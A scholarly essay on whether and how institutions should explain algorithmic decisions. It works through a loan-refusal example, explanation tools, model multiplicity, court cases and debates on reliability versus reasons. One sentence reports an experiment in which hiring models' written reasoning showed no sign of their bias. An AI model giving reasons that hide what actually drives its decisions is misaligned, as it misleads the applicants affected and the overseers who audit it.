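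These results are less damning than they sound because they cover only what Dana could conclude with certainty if the bank's model might be any member of a huge class, however contrived. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about probabilities to future work. An explanation can also be correct and still count as "uninformative". In a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, SHAP correctly measures how much Dana's debt contributed to her own score, but it is uninformative by this definition if the separate contributions can be complicated enough.

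The definition matters most when an applicant draws a conclusion beyond the explanation. Say the bank tells Dana that it would have approved her with 3,000 dollars of card debt. The debt on her application isn't hers and her real figure is zero, so she will assume that she should have had the loan. But the network might treat zero card debt as a sign that someone has never borrowed, and refuse her anyway. The bank can find out without an explanation by running her application with the right figure.

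### Tests on credit models

A theory that covers every possible model may be too pessimistic about the ones lenders use. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab with Stanford's business school, tested explanation tools on credit models. The researchers trained the models on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression, and the complex ones included a boosted model (XGBoost) and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They then took 3,000 credit card applicants whose risk of default, as predicted by the boosted model, was above 10%, the study's cut-off for refusal. Five companies and four open-source tools each listed four factors behind every refusal.

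Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusal, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. In one test, they found the applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named factors. If those factors account for the refusal, the model should refuse this applicant too. In another test, they improved the refused applicant's four factors and checked whether the model would then approve the application.

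| How the tool chose four factors | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful factors | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP did well when it ranked factors by how much they hurt the applicant, while LIME did little better than chance. Some tools, including two of the three LIME versions, ranked factors by the size of their influence in either direction, so their explanations could include something that had counted in the applicant's favour. This may explain part of LIME's poor results. But even with the best LIME version, 20% of lookalikes were approved, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP version that ranked by harm.

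A lender with a complex model can therefore find four factors that really are associated with refusal. But the 4% is only an average, so Dana's bank should check applicants similar to her before it sends the letter. It also shouldn't expect four factors to account for much of the decision. The complex models still refused 87% of applicants after the four factors identified by SHAP were improved, partly because each of several hundred inputs carries little weight and partly because many of these applicants were far from the cut-off.

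Good tools also disagreed with one another. Two SHAP versions that ranked by harm shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors when explaining the same complex model's decision on the same applicant, and two LIME versions shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues say that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears after allowing for related factors, such as several measures of late payment that contain much the same information. Their figures only partly support this. When they sorted the factors into 14 groups by description, the overlap between the good SHAP versions rose only from 1.8 to 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they grouped the factors by four broad types of loan, but the average for all tools, good and bad, was then 3.5.

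The companies had more trouble with recourse. The researchers asked for changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average the proposals worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, but only 36% under the boosted model and 27% under the neural network. For the neural network, the average proposal contained 137 changes. On both complex models, two companies' proposals for the same person typically had nothing in common in more than 80% of cases.

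Blattner and colleagues warn that their models were less refined than those in commercial use. Their data supplier hid the names of many factors, so they couldn't test the wording that a customer would see. They also didn't test whether any refusal was right, a question an applicant has to address to contest one.

### What a surprising explanation shows

Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether a local explanation can help with that. They distinguish between three decisions: the one a lender makes, the one that the true facts and probabilities support, and the one that turns out to be right. This distinction leads them to four levels of complaint, from strongest to weakest.

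| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The lender refused someone who would repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true facts put her above the cut-off | Corrected entries, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender gets the decision wrong for her or someone very similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
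| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is off for her or someone very similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

Only the top two give the lender a reason to reverse the decision. Nearly every model makes mistakes on some cases similar to any given applicant's, so proving one of the lower two hardly distinguishes her case from anyone else's.

One of their examples comes from a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree refused someone who had asked for 1,344, and would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd, because two nearly identical applications should get the same answer and a bigger loan should be harder to get. If those rules of thumb are right, the tree has made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. (It was also a bad tree. It was right about 68% of borrowers, and approving everyone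 would have been right about 70%.)

An invented model shows why the explanation can't establish which decision is wrong. Suppose a single number x describes each applicant and is also the true probability that the applicant repays. The lender estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, and approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5.

- An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender rightly refuses. Someone very similar, with x = 0.26, gets 0.52 and a loan. The refused applicant has found a real inconsistency, but the error is in the other person's favour.
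- An applicant with x = 0.6 gets 0.8 and a loan, which is also right. LIME would report that a higher x lowers the chance of approval, when it should raise it. The model is plainly wrong about the direction, yet everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7 gets the right decision.

Anchors have a similar limit, with one qualification. Suppose the bank's anchor is that it refuses people with large card debts, and Dana replies that anyone with a year's repayments in savings should get the loan. If her rule is correct and some people fit both descriptions, the bank is wrongly refusing somebody. In the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues use, the rule covers people near the applicant but not the applicant. If Dana herself has the savings and her rule has no exceptions, the bank was wrong to refuse her too. So a correct rule can sometimes prove more than they suggest, although few lending rules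 are that reliable and the anchor adds nothing to the proof.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence outside the explanation to reach the higher levels. One kind comes from the choices a bank makes when it trains a model. The data leave many of these choices open, including the random numbers that start the training. Other choices would have produced other models, often just as accurate overall but with different answers for particular people, which is called *predictive multiplicity*.

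Suppose the bank trains ten models that are equally good, and on Dana's file seven refuse and three approve. Either refusal or approval is the right decision given her true facts. If it is refusal, three of the ten models are wrong about her, and if it is approval, seven are. So a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 0.3 chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version:

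P(the decision is wrong on her facts) ≥ min{ P(a model approves her), P(a model refuses her) }

The probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from all those the bank's training procedure could have produced. The result is correct but easy to overinterpret.

The 0.3 applies before anyone knows what the chosen model decided, so it is not the chance that Dana's refusal was wrong. If refusal is right on her facts, the risk was that the bank would pick one of the three models that wrongly approve her, and it didn't. The bound would also be 0.3 if three models refused her and seven approved, but Dana would then have a much stronger complaint, because most of the equally good models would approve her. With seven refusing, refusal is still the better guess if the models are the only evidence. The split seems a good reason to review her case, but it would not be enough on its own to reverse the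 refusal.

The bound also assumes that the bank had no good reason to prefer the model it used. If the bank chose that model because it treats groups of applicants more evenly, the ten models are no longer interchangeable. Three approvals out of ten is only a rough estimate, and the true share of models that would approve Dana could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The bank must also draw the models without looking at her file, or it could keep retraining until they all gave the same decision.

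Finally, the argument depends on the entries in her file being correct. If the card debt isn't hers, all ten models may still refuse her because of it, and the bound would then fall to zero even though the refusal is plainly wrong.

The models' scores matter as well as their votes. If the ten models' scores for Dana range from 0.74 to 0.83, she is a borderline case and the scores barely differ. If they range from 0.40 to 0.95, the bank knows very little about how likely she is to repay. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists this range among its measures of multiplicity. Another is the share of model pairs that disagree, which is 21 out of 45, or 47%, for a seven-to-three split. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers measure such disagreement for each person, as part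 of evaluating accuracy under the EU's AI Act.

The number of applicants who face such a split depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right about 90 people in 100 might make the same ten mistakes, or they might disagree about as many as twenty people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than the worst case suggests, even where many equally good models exist. But the reasons given for a decision can still differ considerably between models. When Blattner and colleagues applied the same kind of SHAP tool to their boosted model and their neural network, the two lists of four factors for the same applicant overlapped by only 30% on average. The tool may not be at fault, since the two models may have learned different patterns.

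A bank could try to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes ways to make equally accurate models agree more, giving up some accuracy where necessary. That would make the bank's decisions less arbitrary, but models that agree can still be wrong. It is also unclear how much the choice of model affects the outcome when an officer makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity generally hasn't tested this.

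### Wrong entries and neglected facts

Dana has better evidence if she can show that the debt belongs to someone else. The bank can then enter the correct figure and rerun the network. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if her score then rises above 0.80, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standards, because the bank could defend it only by doubting the model it relies on. They want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them try a limited number of alternative inputs themselves.

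This argument assumes that the model gives the right decision once it has the right facts, while the argument from multiplicity depends on doubting that. Dana can still use both, because she can hold the bank to its network's decision without trusting the network herself. But if her corrected score is only just above 0.80, the bank might point out that she would still be refused under some of its other models, so the safest course is to run the corrected file through all ten.

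The third kind of evidence is a fact missing from the model's inputs. Dana might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which none of the network's forty inputs covers. The refusal could then be right given those inputs and wrong given everything the bank now knows. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra facts will not, on average, increase the number of mistakes made by a lender who makes the best possible use of its information. The proof assumes that the lender has those facts about everyone, good or bad, whereas applicants will mostly send in good news. The lender also has no model that shows how much weight to give a contract, so Dana has to argue for it and an officer has to judge. Even with such evidence, some wrong refusals will go uncorrected, because nobody could show in advance that someone whose finances look hopeless will win the lottery and repay in full.

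Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for the entries on file, which people can request, and for extra facts, because people may express their point of view. It is weakest for multiplicity, because the Court of Justice required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and Dana's bank never applied the other nine models to her.

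### What a counterfactual can still do

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about wrong entries with a different argument. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to state the ratio she needed, which she could compare with her real one. If it mentioned her savings instead, it would not help her. Showing her the record is simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote also want people to be able to test their own changes on the model, but they would limit the number of tests because someone with enough queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

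Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals in other cases, partly because they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should overturn a decision. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't a vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. His diagnosis is then the kind of neglected fact that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a decision. But he would have to know a fair amount about iron and anaemia to make the connection.

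The two papers differ most over discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They object to counterfactuals because inconsistent decisions on two similar applications don't show which decision was wrong. That doesn't matter if the complaint is about the lender's reasons. If Dana would have got the loan had she been white, with everything else the same, the bank has treated her race as a reason, whether or not she would have repaid. Huang and Grote think this is enough for her to demand that the bank revoke the decision, even if race wasn't the main factor and even if the model treats racial groups equally on average.

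A rejected applicant needs the right counterfactual, and the bank has little incentive to provide it. A black woman might still be refused if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accepted if both were. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With three such attributes and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

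Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for mechanistic interpretability too, though they didn't examine it. They seem to be right about complaints over whether someone would repay, but not about complaints that a decision relied on forbidden grounds. If neutralising the model's gender direction gets Tom his interview, he has much the same evidence that a counterfactual about gender would give him.

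## Whether a reliable process is justification enough

Dana's bank could react to all these difficulties by giving up on explaining single decisions. It has better evidence about its network as a whole, and it could offer her that instead. The argument for letting it do so has four steps:

1. Institutions owe people reasons in order to prevent wrong or arbitrary decisions.
2. Evidence about a whole model can show that it is accurate and uses only proper grounds.
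3. A decision that comes from such a process is justified.
4. Institutions therefore don't also owe people reasons for each decision.

The bank's letter might then read: "Our model scored your application below our cut-off. Independent testers found that it predicts repayment better than our loan officers did, and that it does not rely on race or sex. We enclose their report." This letter would break American credit rules and probably European ones, but the law could be requiring the wrong thing.

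### What defenders would offer instead of reasons

The best-known version of the argument comes from medicine. Alex London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors had good evidence that the drugs helped, and that was enough to justify prescribing them. London thinks the same should apply to a diagnostic system that has proved accurate at a specific task. Insisting on a less accurate system because doctors can understand it would harm some patients.

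Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, but they start from the flaws in the explanations. A heat map laid over a chest X-ray can show a doctor which part of the lung influenced a model, but not whether the model picked up signs of pneumonia there or some meaningless texture in the image. Ghassemi et al. would rather developers tested their systems thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals.

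Durán and Jongsma (2021) supply a theory of knowledge for this in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On this view, we are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives correct results most of the time. We can establish that without seeing inside it, using evidence such as tests of the software, its record in earlier use and the expert knowledge that went into it. But Durán and Jongsma do not take the third step of the argument, because they hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing that an operation has a 60% chance of success, and still has to ask whether this patient should have it. Their theory could justify the bank in believing the figure of 0.76, but the refusal would need further support.

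Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that American officials can meet the law's demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They separate "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what officials are doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to say why. In their view, neither requires anything close to total openness. Most of the government algorithms they describe only advised officials, for example by flagging tax returns for audit or directing inspectors to restaurants that were likely to have broken hygiene rules. A general account seems quite adequate there, because an inspector who finds a clean kitchen doesn't fine the owner. But Coglianese and Lehr also expect algorithms to start settling individual cases by themselves, and then no person will check the algorithm's prediction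 before it takes effect.

In *Transparency as Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) argue that institutions should publish much more. Under *design publicity*, an institution states the goal its algorithm serves, how the developers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the algorithm achieves it. Dana could then learn, for instance, that her bank had built its network to predict profit rather than repayment, and could object to that. But the reasons she got would be reasons for the rule.

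*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2024) gives the most philosophical version of this argument. To ask for someone's reasons is to treat them as a rational being, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system has reasons but often keeps them secret. Taylor also doubts that anyone can reliably find out which factors made a difference to a complex system's output, and warns that a real right to explanation would require overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else. The alternative is to judge systems by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, however the system works internally.

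The doubt about finding the factors that made a difference is weaker for a loan model than for many other systems, since the bank can change an entry on Dana's application and run it again. A simplified explanation can also be correct. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says that the engine died because he forgot the clutch. He leaves out nearly all the physics and is still right, because none of it would have changed which pedal he needed to press. Taylor's remark about the cloud is harder to answer if we think Dana is questioning the network, but she wrote to the bank, which chose the network, the cut-off and the forty items, and can fairly be asked to defend them. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect an individual's autonomy, and Dana could read a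 year of the bank's approval statistics without learning what to do next.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go furthest in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that for most decisions a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It's hard to see how anyone could check that, because an institution that gives no explanations can't count the unjustified decisions that only an explanation would reveal.

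### What people do with reasons

The first step of the argument treats reasons as a safeguard against error, but Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, thinks they do more. The right she defends protects what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to have a say in the rules, to plan around them, and to hold decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and employers. Even a system that never made a mistake could leave people unable to plan. If Dana doesn't know that lenders count card debt against her, she can't decide to pay it off before she applies.

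A defender of the argument could reply that auditors are better than applicants at catching mistakes. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the rejections might be discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most people would not have known what to make of the same evidence. To see that a test is a bad way to choose staff, they would need to know the employer's reasons for relying on it.

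The burden of proof makes this worse. Huang and Grote observe that developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable, while the affected person has to find the error in the decision about her. A bank that sends Dana only the testers' report has met its own burden but given her nothing she can use to find an error.

Vredenburgh does not oppose the whole argument, since she asks mostly for general information. She wants institutions to give a high-level description of their rules and the main reasons for having them. They should also explain what people generally need to do to get the result they want, and provide free experts to help them use this information. She does not think institutions usually have to disclose what motivated a particular decision.

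Her best evidence is an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, which spread a person's income for the year evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would record her as earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she claimed, and send her a demand for money she didn't owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases without an explanation of their individual notices.

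That worked because the rule was one line of arithmetic and workers knew what they had earned, so each could apply the general account to herself. For systems without such a simple rule, Vredenburgh suggests that institutions explain their decisions with a surrogate model, even if it is only roughly right. This is the weakest part of her proposal, because the surrogate may be wrong about the case someone wants to dispute.

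She does limit it where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to. There she would forbid systems so opaque that people can't learn how to follow the rules. She allows vaguer explanations when the institution is distributing benefits. She thinks American law already draws a similar line, since lenders have to give reasons for every refusal, while employers have to justify their hiring methods only once there is evidence of unfairness. She also thinks a personal explanation matters less where lenders use several scoring models, presumably because someone who scores badly under one may do better under another.

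Vredenburgh shows that accuracy alone is not enough, since a perfectly accurate system could still leave people helpless. But she doesn't show that everyone needs reasons for their own case. That depends on whether they can work out their own result from the general account.

### People whom a good model gets wrong

The second step relies on tests of the whole model, and the accuracy they measure is an average, like the agreement rates of surrogates and circuits. A model that is right about 9,500 of 10,000 applicants could be right about only 100 of the 200 seasonal workers among them, which is no better than tossing a coin.

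Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that a decision-maker may not presume that an accurate rule suits the person it is applied to. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and the more serious the harm, the more care is required. They note that exceptions can arise because the training data include few people like her, the model is too simple to capture what is different about her, the world has changed since the data were collected, or the model never sees the fact that sets her apart. The British exam results of 2020, which Taylor mentions, are an example of the last cause. An automated calculation took schools' expected performance into account, so a brilliant student at a struggling school could get a lower grade for reasons that had nothing to do with her.

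Collecting more facts about each person helps only up to a point. It can even backfire, because the more precisely a model describes someone, the fewer past cases resemble her. Some of the uncertainty is also about things that haven't happened yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who has to decide, when a child is born, whether to lock the child up for life based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the official used every fact available that day, nearly everyone would think the decision monstrous.

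One reply is that human decision-makers also get unusual people wrong, and that a more accurate model will get fewer of them wrong. Cen and Raghavan accept that all rules have exceptions, but answer that different people make different mistakes. One employer may like a CV that another rejected, but if a hundred employers use the same screening software, they can all reject the same person.

Cen and Raghavan's right fits oddly into this dispute because it is not a right to reasons. An institution could respect it by measuring how uncertain the model is about Dana, for instance from how far equally good models disagree about her, and having someone look at her file if the uncertainty is high. Dana does not have to prove that the model made a mistake, which would often be impossible. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail before trial, for example, can never show that he would have turned up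 to court. They reject the inference from "this model is reliable" to "this model is reliable about you", but leave open whether extra scrutiny or an explanation should supply the missing justification.

The jail example also points to a problem with the tests. Dana's bank tested its network on past loans, so it knows what happened to the people it lent to, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cen and Raghavan make the same point about universities, which never see how the students they rejected would have done. The evidence of accuracy is therefore weakest for people who were turned down, who are the ones asking for reasons.

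A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote give the example of a health system that uses the cost of a patient's care to stand for how much care the patient needs. Cost understates need wherever people get less treatment than they need. Testing how well the model predicts costs would never reveal this problem, but design publicity would bring this sort of choice into the open. An audit can give good evidence that a model generally avoids improper grounds, but an unusual applicant may still be an exception to that too.

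### The spectators at the rodeo

Even if the evidence about the model is excellent, the third step may not follow. The classic reason for doubt is a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the thousand people watching a rodeo, 501 got in without paying, and there are no tickets or witnesses to show which ones. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. A civil court normally needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. The probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%, so it seems that he should lose.

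Many people think the defendant clearly should not lose. If he does, the organiser could sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect from 499 people who had already paid. Yet finding everyone liable would produce 499 wrong verdicts, slightly fewer than the 501 from finding nobody liable. A defender of statistical evidence can fairly ask why finding nobody liable is better.

Low probability can't be the whole explanation. Many people feel the same unease if 950 of the thousand got in free, but they would accept the word of a steward who says he saw the man climb the fence, even if such stewards are right only 80% of the time. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that the difference is causal. If the steward is right, he accuses the man because the man climbed the fence, while the head count has no such connection to this man in particular.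 In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher consider what would have happened if the man had paid. The steward would probably not have accused him, but the head count would have been practically the same. They add that this matters in practice, because if courts decided cases by head counts, a spectator would be liable whether he paid or not, and the threat of liability would give him no reason to pay.

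Dana's score resembles the head count in that it is the same for everyone with her entries and doesn't show whether she is one of the 76 in every 100 who would repay. But the score is based on Dana's own income and debts, which affect whether she can repay, while the only fact the head count uses about the man is that he was there.

The more important difference is what each decision claims. A verdict against the spectator is a claim that he did something, and if he did, someone could have seen it. A default on Dana's loan hasn't happened and, if the bank refuses her, never will, so it can't have left any traces. A bank that had to wait for such evidence could never refuse anybody, and a loan officer who read her file by hand would be no better placed. The puzzle therefore doesn't count against the refusal as long as the bank claims only that the loan carries more risk than it accepts. It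 would count heavily against the bank if it wrote to Dana that she would not have repaid, which is probably false on the bank's own figures.

It also counts against using a score to establish what somebody has already done. Say a welfare office has a model that is right about 95% of the people it flags for fraud. A claimant who loses her benefits based on that figure is in the same position as the spectator when 950 people got in free. The office could reply that its model is more like the steward, because it flagged her for submitting the same invoice twice. That would be a good reply, but the office can give it only if it knows what the model responded to in her case. It has to give her a reason, and a general report on the model's accuracy won't contain one.

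### Whether people get away with less

Defenders of opaque models often complain of a double standard, and Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this complaint in detail in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People can always give reasons for their decisions, but these often don't describe how they actually decided. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later talk about income. Nobody requires the officer to show how their brain reached the decision. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords wanted to keep AI systems out of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the systems could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if that meant delaying useful systems.

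Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain a thing's behaviour by its physical makeup, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. Ordinary justification is of the third kind. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, describing her neurons would add nothing useful. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to be of this kind too, and regard descriptions of a system's inner workings as a poor ideal.

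This is a fair objection to requiring Dana's bank to send her a circuit, but it doesn't support sending her no reasons. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and dispute only its form. A human officer who gave Dana only evidence of his excellent record would not meet the standard they describe.

People sometimes invent the reasons they give for their decisions, but a stated reason can be useful even when it is a poor guide to how they decided. A loan officer who tells Dana "you owe too much" has committed himself to that reason. If she shows that she doesn't owe the money, he has to reconsider, and if he lends to the next person with the same income and debts, she can ask why.

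*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard with two arguments, the first of which concerns faulty design. A Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a sensor sent its control system a false reading and the system pushed the nose down. An investigator needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor, and it is no use to say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. Engineers are responsible for the design and can inspect and change it far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so it is reasonable to ask more of them.

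They also argue that some models have no reasons we could report. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that corresponds to no human concept. An explanation in everyday terms would only approximate that combination, and nobody could confirm that it matched.

The Boeing argument is convincing, but it concerns investigators and engineers, who need to understand the system as a whole. It doesn't show that a passenger, or Dana, is entitled to reasons. The argument about pixels fits a loan model less well. The network may combine Dana's entries in ways nobody can name, but the entries are things like income and debt, and the bank can truthfully say what would have happened if one of them had been different.

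Hill gives a different answer in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Even if people and machines are equally opaque, human opacity is familiar and much the same from one person to the next, while each AI system may be opaque in its own way. We roughly know how a prejudiced loan officer goes wrong, but a model could discriminate in some new way and offer a respectable reason for it. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment gives this empirical claim some support, since the models' written reasoning showed no sign of their bias. Still, Hill's point is a reason to study models more closely before anyone uses them, and a plausible sentence in each rejection letter would not address it.

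### What two courts accepted

American judges have had to decide what can substitute for an explanation when a vendor keeps its formula secret. The Houston school district used EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to students' test results, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, which sold the system, treated the method as a trade secret. Washington, D.C. had a comparable system, and Vredenburgh reports that teachers there could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

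In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. The federal court disagreed, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between such a policy and a legitimate aim, and a crude measure of teaching can meet that test. But the court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the procedure was unfair. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the grounds in enough detail to show any mistake, and the district accepted that teachers could not independently verify their scores. A typing error or a fault in the code could have led to a dismissal without anyone noticing, and correcting one teacher's score might have changed other teachers' scores.

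So the court accepted a general case for the policy but would not let that settle an individual dismissal. It also wanted teachers to be able to check their scores, which is not quite the same as having them explained. A teacher who could recalculate her score would know that it was correct without necessarily knowing what in her teaching had produced it. The court did not demand that SAS publish its formula. If the district could not use the scores fairly while the formula stayed secret, it could stop using them for dismissals. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

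*State v. Loomis* (2016) reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its method was secret, and that his sentence was not individualized because the program compared him with groups of other offenders.

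The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It did not require an explanation of how COMPAS had reached Loomis's scores, because he could see the scores and check the facts that went into them, which came from his own answers and public records. It also relied on the judge having had other grounds for the sentence, and the judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same one without COMPAS. For future cases, the court ruled that judges may not use these scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.

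The court held that the sentence did not depend on the program. It did not hold that the program's reliability justified the sentence, although people sometimes cite the case as approval of secret algorithms in sentencing. The court's last warning is close to the objection about the rodeo. The weakest part of the ruling is its trust in the judge's later statement. If Zerilli and colleagues are right about how people account for their decisions, a judge may sincerely believe that a score made no difference and be mistaken.

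The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In Houston, a teacher could be dismissed on the score alone, so teachers had to be able to check the calculation. In Wisconsin, the court found enough reasons for the sentence apart from the score and was satisfied that Loomis could check the inputs. Neither court treated a good general record as a substitute for both a way to check the score and other reasons for the decision.

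### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument depends on features that vary a great deal between settings.

| Setting | What the decision claims | How mistakes come to light | The person's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | This patient probably has this illness | Further tests, or the course of the illness | Refuse treatment or get a second opinion |
| Triage | This patient should be seen before that one | The patient gets worse while waiting | Few, but staff can reassess |
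| Loan | Lending to this person is too risky for us | Hardly ever after a refusal | Often another lender |
| Dismissal | This employee did the job badly | Mainly if the employee challenges it | Find another job |
| Denial of a benefit | This person does not qualify | Mainly if the person appeals | Usually none |
| Punishment | This person deserves this sentence | Mainly on appeal | None |

The argument that reliability is enough works best for diagnosis. The doctor and the patient want the same thing, and a wrong diagnosis often becomes apparent, so a hospital can keep checking whether its system is reliable. London's comparison with aspirin works because doctors could likewise see whether the pain went away. The patient can also refuse treatment. Even then, as Durán and Jongsma insist, a reliable diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about it.

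Writing an explanation for each patient in triage could cause more deaths than it prevented. Somebody has to wait whatever the hospital does, and a nurse can move a patient up the queue an hour later. These points weigh against requiring individual explanations, even though patients compete for attention and most can't go elsewhere, which might seem to strengthen their claim to reasons. But the hospital does have to rank patients by the right thing. If its system predicts the cost of care when it should predict need, its accuracy does not justify the ranking.

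A loan falls in between. The bank makes a claim about risk, which statistics can support, and Dana can usually try another lender. But the bank rarely finds out which of its refusals were wrong, and if other lenders use similar models, they may refuse her too.

Punishment and dismissal are harder cases because they usually rest on a claim about what someone has done, and they carry blame. Even an accurate forecast of reoffending doesn't measure how bad the present offence was. In a related ruling, *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose the death penalty automatically for a category of crime, and that the sentencing court must consider the particular person and offence. Cen and Raghavan cite the ruling as an example of a harm too grave to be decided by a general rule.

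Denying someone a benefit need not involve blame, but here the argument conflicts with the law that created the benefit. If a statute gives support to everyone whose income is below a certain level, a woman whose income is below it has a right to the money. The office that turns her down may use a model that is right 98% of the time about people who resemble her. But her right depends on her own income, so the office still has to say which condition it thinks she fails.

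## How model-risk practice treats models that cannot be explained

The argument from reliability holds only if somebody competent has checked the model. Banks do this through *model risk management*, which includes the testing, independent review, monitoring and governance used to limit harm from faulty or misused models. Regulators have begun to discuss what a bank should do when a model works well but its reviewers can't explain it. They mostly suggest *compensating controls*, which are safeguards used when a preferred one, here an adequate explanation, is unavailable. These controls can make the bank's network much safer for its customers as a group, but few of them would help Dana with her refusal.

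### What validation establishes

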